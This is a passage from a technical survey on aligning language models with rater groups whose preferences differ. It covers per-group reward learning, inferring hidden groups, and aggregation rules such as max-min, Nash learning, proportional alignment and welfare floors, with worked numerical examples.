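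Some evidence from human raters suggests that a learned distribution can reflect real disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its score distributions had multiple peaks more often on examples where raters disagreed more strongly. Separate peaks suggest that raters fall into camps, which a single measure of spread can't show, but they don't show which raters are in each camp.

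## Learning a separate reward for each group of raters

A developer who records which rater made each comparison can fit a separate reward to each group of raters. A larger pool can then help a minority, because each comparison its members add brings their group's reward closer to their own preferences, and the majority's comparisons don't affect it. When a single reward is fitted to all raters, extra raters from the same population usually make it more certain that the majority's preference will win on contested pairs.

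Suppose, as before, that a 20% minority picks $a$ over $b$ in 10% of its choices, while the majority picks $a$ in 90%. The pooled reward is about 1.05 higher for $a$ than for $b$, however many raters there are. A reward learned from the minority alone is higher for $b$, by $\log 9$, or about 2.20. With 20 comparisons from the minority on this pair, the standard error of that difference is about 0.75, and with 2,000 it is about 0.07.

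Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, state the general rule for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the weights for group $u$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

plus a small regularization term. Here $N_u$ is the number of comparisons made by the group's own members, so halving the error takes four times as many. The total size of the pool matters only because a larger pool usually contains more members of the group.

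### Sorting raters by their choices

If the records show each rater's group, the developer can simply divide the comparisons. If they show only an identifier for each rater, the developer has to infer the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden groups. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and then repeats two steps:

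1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices. For rater $h$, this is the model $u$ with the largest value of $\prod_{k \in h} \sigma\big(r_u(x_k,w_k) - r_u(x_k,l_k)\big)$, the product of the probabilities it gives to all the choices the rater made.
2. Refit each reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, using only the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.

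Suppose a rater has judged ten contested pairs and sided with the majority on three of them. One reward model gives the majority's choice a 70% probability on each pair, and the other gives it 30%. The rater's choices are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30, times as likely under the second model, so the rater joins that model's group. Pairs on which both models give the same probabilities don't affect the assignment. The starting models must differ, because identical models would fit every rater equally well.

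Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on raters simulated by GPT-4. Each of their three datasets mixed 30 training users from one group with 30 from another group with different preferences. After the fourth round, the procedure had sorted all 60 correctly. This was an easy test because the two groups were the same size, the researchers set the number of groups in advance, and every user followed written preferences. They also tested ratios of majority to minority users up to 10:1, but only for the single pooled reward.

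Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a softer version that divides each rater among the groups. If $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of group $k$'s share of the raters and $P_{i,k}$ is the product of probabilities for rater $i$ under group $k$, the rater's weight in that group is

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k P_{i,k}}{\sum_l \eta_l P_{i,l}}$$

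The next estimate of $\eta_k$ is the average of the weights $\gamma_{i,k}$ over all raters. The method then trains a policy for each group with DPO, weighting each comparison by its rater's $\gamma_{i,k}$.

They tried this on 1,500 simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions according to national polling data. Accuracy averaged 73.0% across the four countries with one pooled policy, 73.5% with EM and 74.0% with separate policies trained on the true country labels. With EM, accuracy rose the most for the British, the smallest group at 15% of users, from 68.1% to 71.0%, but fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. These figures somewhat overstate EM's performance, because each country was scored using whichever of the trained policies suited it best.

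### Hidden groups that pairs cannot reveal

Sometimes the choices don't contain enough information to recover the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with two equally large groups whose preferences are mirror images. If one group prefers $a$ to $b$ by a reward difference of $t$, the other prefers $b$ by the same amount, and the share of choices that go to $a$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

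If each rater makes one comparison, even an infinite pool can't tell these groups apart from raters with no preference.

Asking raters to choose a favorite among three responses can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose the responses to a political question lean left, neutral and right, with values of −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature. Half the raters give this feature a weight of 2 and half give it −2. In the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing a response from a set is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Every pair splits 50–50, but when raters see all three responses, only 12% choose the neutral one. If the weights were 1 and −1, 24% would choose it, and if raters had no preference, a third would.

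Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that with unlimited raters, one such choice per rater is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes a reward that is linear in known features, responses that vary enough on those features, and no connection between a rater's preferences and the responses they see. The last condition fails in datasets such as PRISM, where participants chose their own topics. The theorem also doesn't identify each rater's preferences, so a developer might learn that half the raters lean left without knowing which ones.

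Their experiment shows that practice can fall far short of the theorem. They invented three personality types, two of them mirror images, and had each simulated user choose once among phrases describing personality traits. When users chose between two phrases, EM predicted the preferences of the mirror-image types with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. When they chose among three, accuracy was 58.4% for both types. Models trained on a large dataset with the true types reached 76% and 77%.

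The impossibility proof applies only when each rater makes a single comparison. A second comparison by the same rater would reveal the mirror-image groups. If the developer knows there are exactly two groups, three independent choices per rater on the same pair can recover the three unknowns, which are one group's share and each group's probability of choosing $a$. Three groups have five unknowns and need five choices per rater. Aiyer and Shao showed that no fixed number of repeats is always enough when the number of groups is unlimited.

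A developer could also collect many varied comparisons from each rater and fit each person's reward separately. But the comparisons needed grow with the number of weights in the reward, so a reward with 4,000 features would require thousands of comparisons per rater. Grouping raters reduces how many each must provide by assuming that many of them share the same weights.

### When the number of groups is wrong

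The procedure chooses the groups that best explain the data as a whole, so it can miss a small minority if the developer allows too few groups. Suppose half of all raters prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, while 4% hold an uncommon view on religion. Everyone follows their preference 80% of the time, and the dataset has as many comparisons about length as about religion. If only two groups are allowed, dividing raters by length improves the fit about six times as much as separating the 4% from everyone else. The procedure therefore divides raters by length, and the majority outvotes the minority on religion in both groups.

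With too many groups, each reward is trained on fewer comparisons, and some rewards may fit random errors. Saravanan and colleagues argue that a developer should establish that the disagreement is stable before training for different groups. In Chidambaram and colleagues' method, memory use also grows in proportion to the number of groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of groups by checking performance on held-out data from every group. Accuracy showed no trend as the number increased, but the average reward margin between preferred and rejected responses peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond that, so they chose four for both datasets. One dataset had four countries, but the other had only three personality types. The check also requires data from every group, which a developer who doesn't know that a minority exists may not have.

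Even with the right number of groups, EM can divide raters poorly if it starts from a bad guess. It can also be inaccurate for a tiny group. The table assumes that a 5% minority and the majority disagree on certain pairs, that everyone follows their group's preference 80% of the time, and that the reward models are already correct. Each rater joins the group whose reward better fits their choices.

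| Contested pairs judged per rater | Raters assigned to the wrong group | True minority members among those assigned to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 10% | 31% |
| 5 | 6% | 46% |
| 9 | 2% | 72% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 93% |

With three contested pairs per rater, the procedure would put 14% of raters in the minority instead of 5%, and most of that 14% would be majority raters who made mistakes. Their errors would then affect the minority's reward. The softer version reduces this problem by taking the minority's small share into account, but it counts real minority raters mostly as majority raters until they have made several choices typical of the minority.

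These percentages depend on the number of comparisons per rater, not the number of raters. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has about 65 comparisons per rater. If one pair in ten is contested, each rater makes six or seven informative choices, too few to isolate a 5% minority reliably under these assumptions.

### How many labels a small group needs

When the groups are known in advance, there is no need to work out which raters belong together, but a small group may still supply too little data. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) studies this problem with a statistical model that estimates a separate correct label for each group on each item. The model assumes that a rater either gives their group's label or answers carelessly, and it estimates how often each rater is careless.

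In one simulation, 150 annotators labeled 500 items. They answered carelessly 10% of the time, and two groups of annotators had a real disagreement on 20% of the items. The minority group ranged from 10% to 50% of annotators, and each item received between 3 and 15 labels. With a 30% minority, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's labels with 92% accuracy. With a 10% minority, matching that accuracy required more than 15 labels per item.

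Both cases come to about 1.5 minority labels per item, which suggests that the number of minority labels matters more than the total. Under random assignment, a 10% minority also has no annotator on about 59% of items with five labels each, and on about 21% of items with 15. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group covers enough items instead of just collecting more labels. A developer who assigns two minority raters to every item would need far fewer labels than one who relies on random assignment.

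On real ratings, models trained on labels from each demographic group predicted that group's politeness ratings better than models trained on a single label per item, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the annotations, so they did not test the smallest minorities. The raters scored individual texts rather than comparing pairs of responses, but the shortage of minority labels would affect comparisons in the same way.

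### Borrowing data from other groups

A poor estimate of a minority's reward can undermine a training rule meant to protect them. Mukherjee and colleagues trained policies with the max-min rule, which puts the worst-off group first, and varied the minority's share of the data. The rule can only use the estimated rewards, so if the minority's estimate is wrong, training optimizes the policy for the wrong goal.

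Their remedy is to have the groups share part of the reward model. Each group's weights are a mixture of the same few columns:

$$\theta_u = B w_u$$

The matrix $B$ has $K$ columns of $d$ weights, learned from everyone's comparisons, and $w_u$ holds the proportions in which group $u$ mixes the columns. With 768 features and two columns, for example, the minority's data have to determine one mixing proportion instead of 768 weights.

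They tested this on movie reviews and school math problems, using simulated groups that they specified for the model in advance. In the review task, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority mainly wanted positive sentiment and gave some weight to brevity. In the math task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score after max-min training.

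| Minority's share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared structure | Math, separate rewards | Math, shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the policy trained on the groups' true rewards, the minority scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. With separate learned rewards, the minority's score on reviews fell steadily as its share shrank, and sharing columns recovered part of the loss. On math, sharing helped a minority of 10% or less but hurt a larger one. A likely reason is that the shared columns can't express everything distinctive about the minority, and this limitation outweighs the benefit of sharing once the group has enough data of its own.

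Sharing can also lower the majority's score. In a third test, on dialogue, the majority's score fell from −0.119 to −0.329, while a 1% minority's rose from −0.038 to 0.017. All these experiments used small models and artificial preferences.

For the shared model, Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that replaces $N_u$ with the total number of comparisons, $N$. This would mean that every new rater, even one from the majority, improves the estimate of the minority's reward. But the bound can't hold for a group with no comparisons, because a group's mixing proportions have to be learned from its own choices. Majority raters can only help learn the shared columns.

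### A guarantee for every named group

So far each rater has belonged to one group, but people belong to several, such as women, parents and people over 60. Six yes-or-no traits give up to 64 combinations, and fitting each one separately would leave many with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by keeping one mixture of responses for each named group and serving each user a weighted average of their groups' mixtures. A single comparison from a user updates the mixture for every group they belong to.

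The method learns a policy directly, without a reward model, and considers one prompt with $m$ possible responses. The guarantee concerns how much a group could gain, on average, if all its members received some other fixed mixture. Brodkey and colleagues measure this by how often the group would prefer the alternative minus how often it would prefer what it has. With $T$ users making one comparison each, and a share $s_k$ of them in group $k$, this advantage is at most

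$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T s_k}} + \frac{8RH}{T s_k}$$

for all groups at once, with high probability. $R$ depends on the number of responses and how the method chooses pairs. $H$ includes the logarithm of the number of groups, so naming more groups adds little to the error.

The error depends on $T s_k$, the expected number of users in the group, and for large groups it shrinks with the square root of that number. A 50% group has 5,000 members in a pool of 10,000 users, but a 2% group needs a pool of 250,000, 25 times as large, to have as many members and the same error (ignoring a very small change in $H$). Recruiting members of the small group directly would be far cheaper, but the theorem assumes that users are a random sample of the population.

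The formula is more useful for showing how error scales than for deciding how many people to recruit. With four responses, six groups and 95% confidence, it gives a limit of about 1.6 for a group of 1,000 people, even though no advantage can exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 members of the group. If choices follow the individual Bradley-Terry model, the method's distortion within every group also approaches the best worst-case factor, $D$, as the group grows. The distortion can approach 1 when a group's members share a favorite response that the policy is allowed to give.

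In the coffee study, the method performed much better than this guarantee. It did best in every group, and the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A version of the method without groups scored 1.25, so most of the improvement came from using group membership.

The gain over the untrained uniform mixture, at 1.12, was modest. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with the uniform mixture. This study also didn't test a pooled Bradley-Terry reward. The new method requires each user's group memberships at the time of answering, so a developer who must give everyone the same policy can't use it.

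### Partial pooling of individual raters

Between one reward for everyone and one for each rater lies partial pooling, which combines the two in proportion to how much data each rater has supplied. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the standard formula:

$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta^{\text{pool}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}}$ is an estimate from rater $j$'s data alone, $V_j$ is its sampling variance and $\tau^2$ measures how much raters truly differ. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 1 and a rater with 10 ratings has a $V_j$ of 4. That rater's own estimate gets a weight of 20%. The weight rises to 50% with 40 ratings and 80% with 160.

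Raj uses this to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Each rater gets a slope and an offset that convert a shared reward model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. For 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points with one conversion for everyone, 23.7 with a separate conversion for each rater, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so that part comes from learning whether a person tends to give high or low ratings.

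This correction can't restore a minority's preferences on contested pairs. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the conversion keeps all responses in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the individual adjustments. To change the order, a developer would have to apply partial pooling to the reward's own weights or leads.

In the example with the 20% minority, the pooled lead is 1.05 for $a$ and the minority's own lead is 2.20 for $b$. The combined estimate favors $b$ only if the minority's own estimate gets more than 32% of the weight. If the variance of true leads between groups is 0.3, that takes about 18 comparisons from the minority on this pair. With fewer, partial pooling treats the minority's preference as probable noise, and the combined estimate favors $a$. Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average by assuming that people with little data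 resemble everyone else, but this assumption is least true of an unusual minority.

Raj also checked whether demographics could replace individual records. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender was detectably linked to how people used the scale, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their offsets. This is another reason to doubt that a few demographic labels will capture how raters differ, although it concerns rating habits rather than which response people prefer.

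### The privacy cost of identities

These methods need different amounts of personal data. EM and partial pooling need only a stable code that links each rater's choices, not names or demographic details. Ivey and colleagues' model needs a group label for each rater. They acknowledge that this could lead developers to collect more personal data, which developers would have to store responsibly, but they judge the benefit worth the risk. They also suggest inferring groups from behavior, though they didn't test this. Brodkey and colleagues' method needs group membership for users as well as raters, which a developer might take from account settings or a chatbot's memory of past conversations.

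Replacing raters' names with codes gives their privacy limited protection. Dozens of choices about religion, health or politics linked to one code can reveal a good deal about a person, and EM may in effect sort raters by a trait they never disclosed. Members of small groups are the most exposed. A 2% group in a pool of 300 has six people, so anyone who knows who they are can learn something about each of them from the reward fitted to that group. A larger pool makes the group's reward more accurate and less revealing about any one member. A developer can also delete the codes after fitting the rewards, but cannot then sort the raters again if the number of groups turns out to be wrong.

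## Choosing a rule to combine the groups: max-min and its alternatives

Even with a separate reward for each group, a developer who must give everyone the same policy has to combine those rewards. A pooled reward combines them implicitly, according to each group's share of the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes max-min training and Nash learning as ways to make the rule explicit. The choice of rule matters a great deal to a minority, even when the developer knows every group's reward exactly.

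### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues write the max-min rule, which favors the worst-served group, as

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. Group shares don't appear in the formula. Once the developer has a reward for each group, training repeats three steps:

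1. Estimate the average reward that the current policy gives each group.
2. Pick the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy slightly to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy.

The third step uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the update helps one group and hurts another, the second group may become the worst off, in which case the next update favors it.

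These averages cover all prompts, so the rule doesn't protect a group on each prompt separately. A policy could serve a minority badly on questions about religion and make up for it by giving answers of the length that group prefers.

In the small GPT-2 experiment, where the pooled reward had produced positive but long movie reviews, max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. That was an easy case, since one review can satisfy both groups. The larger experiment, with three pairs of opposed groups, was a harder test. The table compares the max-min and single-reward policies' win rates against Tulu2-7B, by each group's standards. The second figure in each cell is for the group that forms the minority at 10:1.

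| Groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The gap between the first and last columns overstates what the rule achieves. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the max-min policies on equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Max-min had a higher win rate than that column for all six groups, but usually by only one to three percentage points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Because GPT-4 acted as both the raters and the judge, the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated the policies.

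### One example under several rules

Suppose two groups value three responses as follows, and ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 80% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Minority, 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Average utility is 0.8 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.36 for C, so a developer who maximizes it always produces A, which gives the minority no utility. If raters choose without error, the Borda count also ranks A first, because A wins 80% of its comparisons with each alternative.

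Max-min scores each response by the lower of its two values, which is 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. If the policy must always give the same response, max-min selects B.

A policy can also mix responses. If it produces B with probability $q$ and C otherwise, the majority's average utility is $0.2 + 0.5q$ and the minority's is $1 - 0.4q$. Both groups get 0.644 when $q$ is 8/9. No other mixture gives the worse-off group more, so this is the max-min policy.

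### Utilities without a zero point

Adding 0.5 to all the minority's values makes them 0.5, 1.1 and 1.5. The differences between responses stay the same, so the minority's members make the same choices and the change can't be detected from comparisons. But the minority now seems better off, so max-min produces A four times in nine and B five times. On the original scale, the minority's utility falls from 0.644 to 0.333.

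Other constants can produce almost any outcome. Adding 1 to the minority's values makes the policy always produce A, and subtracting 0.8 makes it always produce C. When a developer fits a reward model to each group, each model's zero point is arbitrary, so the max-min policy may partly depend on where training happened to put it.

Shirali and colleagues generalize this objection by considering any rule that gives each response a combined score based on the groups' rewards for it. If adding a separate constant to each group's rewards must not change the order of the scores, the difference between two responses' scores can depend only on how much each group's reward differs between the two responses. Under mild conditions, such as continuity, the only rules that meet this requirement are weighted sums plus a constant. For example, adding 0.5 to the minority's values raises every response's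 average utility by 0.1 and leaves A first. The theorem rules out max-min and the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's utilities.

One reply is to fix the zero point by normalizing the rewards. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover rules that score a response partly by the groups' rewards for other responses. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count is exempt for this reason. A developer could, for instance, measure each group's gain over the reference policy. If that policy produces the three responses equally often, the majority's average reward is 0.633 and the minority's is 0.533. Always producing B raises both by 0.067, and no other policy gives a larger gain to the group that gains less.

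Another option is to rescale each group's utilities so that its worst response counts as 0 and its best as 1. Max-min then produces B 40 times out of 41. But rescaling makes the result depend on responses that the policy never produces. For example, adding a fourth response that the minority values at −4 and the majority at 0.5 moves the minority's rescaled values for A, B and C close to 1. The max-min policy then produces A about 60% of the time and B the rest.

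Weighted averages also require an assumption about how the groups' scales compare. If all the minority's values doubled, A and B would tie on average utility at 0.8. The scale can't be determined from comparisons, because a group that answers carefully can look the same as one with strong preferences. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust max-min on raw rewards, but it doesn't make average utility a neutral choice.

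### Tiny, dissatisfied and badly measured groups

Because max-min ignores group size, its policy in the example would be the same if the minority were 0.1% of the population. The other 99.9% would drop from 1 to 0.644 so that the minority could rise from 0 to 0.644. This tradeoff may be right when the minority is the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, but it is much harder to defend when the minority is the users who want a chatbot to insult a rival religion.

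A group that dislikes everything can have even more power. Suppose a third group values A and B at 0.1 and C at 0.2. It is worse off than the others under almost any policy, so max-min always produces C. This raises the third group's utility by at most 0.1, while the majority's falls to 0.2.

Max-min can also go wrong when the reward estimates contain errors. Suppose the developer estimates the minority's value for B at 0.2 instead of the true 0.6. B then no longer looks like a good compromise, so max-min drops it and produces A four times in nine and C the other five. The true expected value for both groups falls from 0.644 to 0.556. Mukherjee and colleagues found in their max-min experiments that small groups face this risk most.

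A developer can reduce this risk by leaving a group out of the minimum until it has enough raters. If the threshold is 100 raters, a group that makes up 2% of the population needs a random pool of about 5,000 to reach it. A larger pool therefore lets the rule protect more minorities, though the smallest are still left out. The developer also has to decide how to divide raters into groups, because a minority merged into a larger group no longer counts separately in the minimum.

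### Minimizing the largest regret

Instead of comparing how well off the groups are, a developer can compare how much each one loses by sharing a policy. A group's regret is the utility of its ideal policy minus the utility it gets:

$$\text{regret}_u(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[r_u(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]$$

The min-max regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret across the groups is smallest. According to Shirali and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues' method, which builds on expectation-maximization, minimizes a form of worst-case regret.

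In the example with two groups, each group's ideal response is worth 1 to it, so regret is 1 minus utility. The rule produces B eight times in nine and C once, as max-min does, and each group has a regret of 0.356. Adding 0.5 to the minority's values raises both the value of its ideal response and its utility by 0.5, so its regret stays the same and the policy doesn't change.

Using regret also prevents a group that dislikes everything from determining the policy. The third group, with values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, can never have a regret above 0.1. This stays below the regret of the other two groups, so the policy is the same as it would be without the third group.

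The rule keeps a minority's loss within the smallest limit that can apply to every group. It doesn't ensure that the minority is well off, because a group with no good options has low regret under any policy. It is also still sensitive to scale, so if the minority's utility gaps doubled, the policy would produce C five times in 13 instead of once in nine. The rule takes more work than max-min, since the developer must first find out how well each group could do with a policy of its own.

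### Nash learning and the majority

Nash learning from human feedback needs neither group rewards nor a zero point, because it works directly with win rates. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response. The developer looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_1,\;y_2\sim\pi_2}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\big]$$

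which is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. This is also a worst case, but over rival policies instead of groups of people.

Nash learning has the best possible worst-case distortion. Gölz and colleagues proved that this guarantee, unlike the pooled reward's, holds for any reference policy, any limit on how far the trained policy may move from that policy, and any way of sampling the comparison pairs.

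But a minority can still get nothing. In the worked example, A beats both rivals by 80% to 20%, so the Nash policy always produces A. Liu and colleagues show that if one response beats every other by majority vote, however small the majority, the only equilibrium is to always produce that response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when two responses are almost tied, Nash learning and unpenalized RLHF both always produce the one with slightly more support.

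Nash learning helps minorities when majority preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which proposed the method, gives an example with three types of people who each have a different favorite. When the types are equally common, the Nash policy produces each favorite a third of the time. Small changes in how common each type is change these probabilities only slightly. A policy that maximizes a single reward would always produce the same response.

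### Matching each group's share

Kim and colleagues instead aim to produce each response roughly as often as people rank it first. A developer who knows the groups can easily do this exactly by picking a random person for each answer and giving that person's favorite. Voting theorists call this a random dictatorship. In the worked example, it produces A 80% of the time and C 20%.

Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. If half the raters rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them BAC and half CAB, even though B is then the favorite of half the raters instead of none.

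Comparisons do set an upper limit on each response's support. Everyone whose favorite is $a$ chooses $a$ against every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed $a$'s lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues produce responses in proportion to this limit:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{m(a)}{\sum_c m(c)}, \qquad m(a) = \min_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

In the worked example, the lowest win rates are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C. The policy therefore produces A two-thirds of the time, and B and C one-sixth of the time each. C, the minority's favorite, gets 17% instead of 20%, and B also gets 17% even though it is nobody's favorite.

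Every response's probability is at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the $m$ values. That sum is 1.2 here, so each group's favorite gets at least 83% of its proportional share. A developer can calculate the guarantee from the comparisons alone, without rater identities. With only two responses, each one's probability equals its share of first choices.

The guarantee can become very weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than a fraction $2/M$ of the proportional share in every case. They also assume that all raters rank the responses without ties and always pick the one they rank higher, but raters make errors. If every rater prefers $a$ but mistakenly picks $b$ one time in five, the rule treats the errors as a 20% minority and produces $b$ 20% of the time.

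Proportional treatment conflicts with majority rule, since a policy that always produces the majority's favorite gives no probability to anyone else's. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by multiplying each $m(a)$ by an exponential factor that favors responses with higher values. They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. The proportional policy beat a randomly chosen movie 60% of the time, and every movie got at least 49% of its proportional share on average. The pooled reward and Nash learning won 78% and 77% of the time, but gave some people's favorites no probability. As the exponential factor grew, their method's results moved toward those of the other two.

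The rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share $w$ can't raise the probability of its favorite above $(1+w)/2$, which is 60% for a 20% minority.

The effect was smaller in language models. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on comparisons that GPT-4.1 made for groups with different preferences about style. The worst-represented group got 50% of its proportional share under the new method and 38% under DPO. The two methods had almost the same win rate against the original model. When the groups differed in expertise, the worst-represented group got only 14% and 13%. GPT-4.1 also classified the responses by group, and its mistakes may have hidden part of the effect.

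Proportional answers may suit opinions and tastes better than questions of harm. If 5% of users want a dangerous answer, a proportional policy is designed to give that answer about 5% of the time. The policy also doesn't match answers to the people who want them. In the worked example, a member of the minority gets A two times in three, even though A is worth nothing to that person.

### Maximizing welfare with a limit on harm

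A developer can also maximize average utility while keeping every group at or above a floor. In the worked example, suppose the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, which gives the minority a utility of 0.533. If each group's floor is its utility under that policy, the best choice is to produce A one time in nine and B the other eight. The minority stays at 0.533 and the majority gets 0.733.

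Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how to do this for a model that faces many questions. Each question $z$ has two options, and $\alpha_z$ is the list of differences between their features. Person $n$ has a weight for each feature, collected in $\theta_n$. If the model picks the first option with probability $p_z$, that person's welfare, relative to a coin toss on every question, is

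$$U_n = \theta_n^\top \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\big]$$

The vector $\psi$ contains everything about the model that affects anyone's welfare. Welfare is linear in $\psi$, whose possible values form a convex set with flat sides. Maximizing average welfare subject to $U_n \ge b_n$ for every person is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. To protect a group instead of each person, the developer sets a floor for the group's average welfare.

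The solution also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for anyone whose utility would otherwise fall below their floor. In the worked example, the floor has the same effect as raising the minority's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 while leaving the majority's at 0.8. With these weights A and B tie, and the floor determines how often the policy produces each. A floor therefore meets the requirement that Shirali and colleagues impose, as long as the developer measures it from a baseline such as the reference policy or a coin toss. If the developer sets everyone's floor as high as possible, the result is a max-min policy.

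Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to real people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Maximizing average welfare left some of these annotators worse off than a coin toss would have, as did using a pooled reward or a random dictatorship. Floors removed these losses but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more.

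The floors for a few people caused most of that loss of welfare. When the researchers left out someone whose floor was binding, everyone else's welfare improved. This resembles the objection that a tiny group can dictate the outcome under max-min, but here the developer can limit the loss by lowering the floor.

The researchers may have estimated some of those people's preferences badly. They estimated 15 weights for each Community Alignment annotator from an average of 57 comparisons. In a separate test, such estimates correctly predicted about 75% of held-out choices. The researchers calculated the welfare effects from the estimated weights and didn't train a language model, so the results don't show how well floors would work in practice.

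They also measured how much welfare random dictatorship loses. Under this rule, nobody has a reason to misreport their preferences. It lost 16% of the best possible average welfare on the kidney data, 26% on Community Alignment and 42% on the trolley problems. Losses were larger where people were more evenly divided.

### Which targets depend on pool size

The table compares the rules in the worked example, with utilities on the original scale.

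| Rule | Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Uses group shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility, Borda count, Nash learning | Always A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | A 80%, C 20% | 0.84 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Proportional alignment | A 67%, B 17%, C 17% | 0.82 | 0.27 | Yes, through win rates |
| Average utility with a floor | A 11%, B 89% | 0.73 | 0.53 | Yes, but not for the floor |
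| Max-min, min-max regret | B 89%, C 11% | 0.64 | 0.64 | No |

Adding raters doesn't change the target of any rule in the table if the groups and their shares stay the same. Average utility, the Borda count, Nash learning, random dictatorship and proportional alignment depend on the groups' preferences and shares. Max-min and min-max regret depend only on preferences, and setting a floor for each group adds only the level of the floor as an input. More raters make the estimates more precise. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a developer maximizes the average welfare of a random sample of raters, the expected loss to the whole population shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of raters.

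Most of the rules depend on each group's share, but max-min and min-max regret do not. If the minority in the example shrank from 20% to 2%, random dictatorship would produce C only 2% of the time, while max-min would still produce it one time in nine. The policy with a floor would also stay the same, because the floor would still require B eight times in nine.

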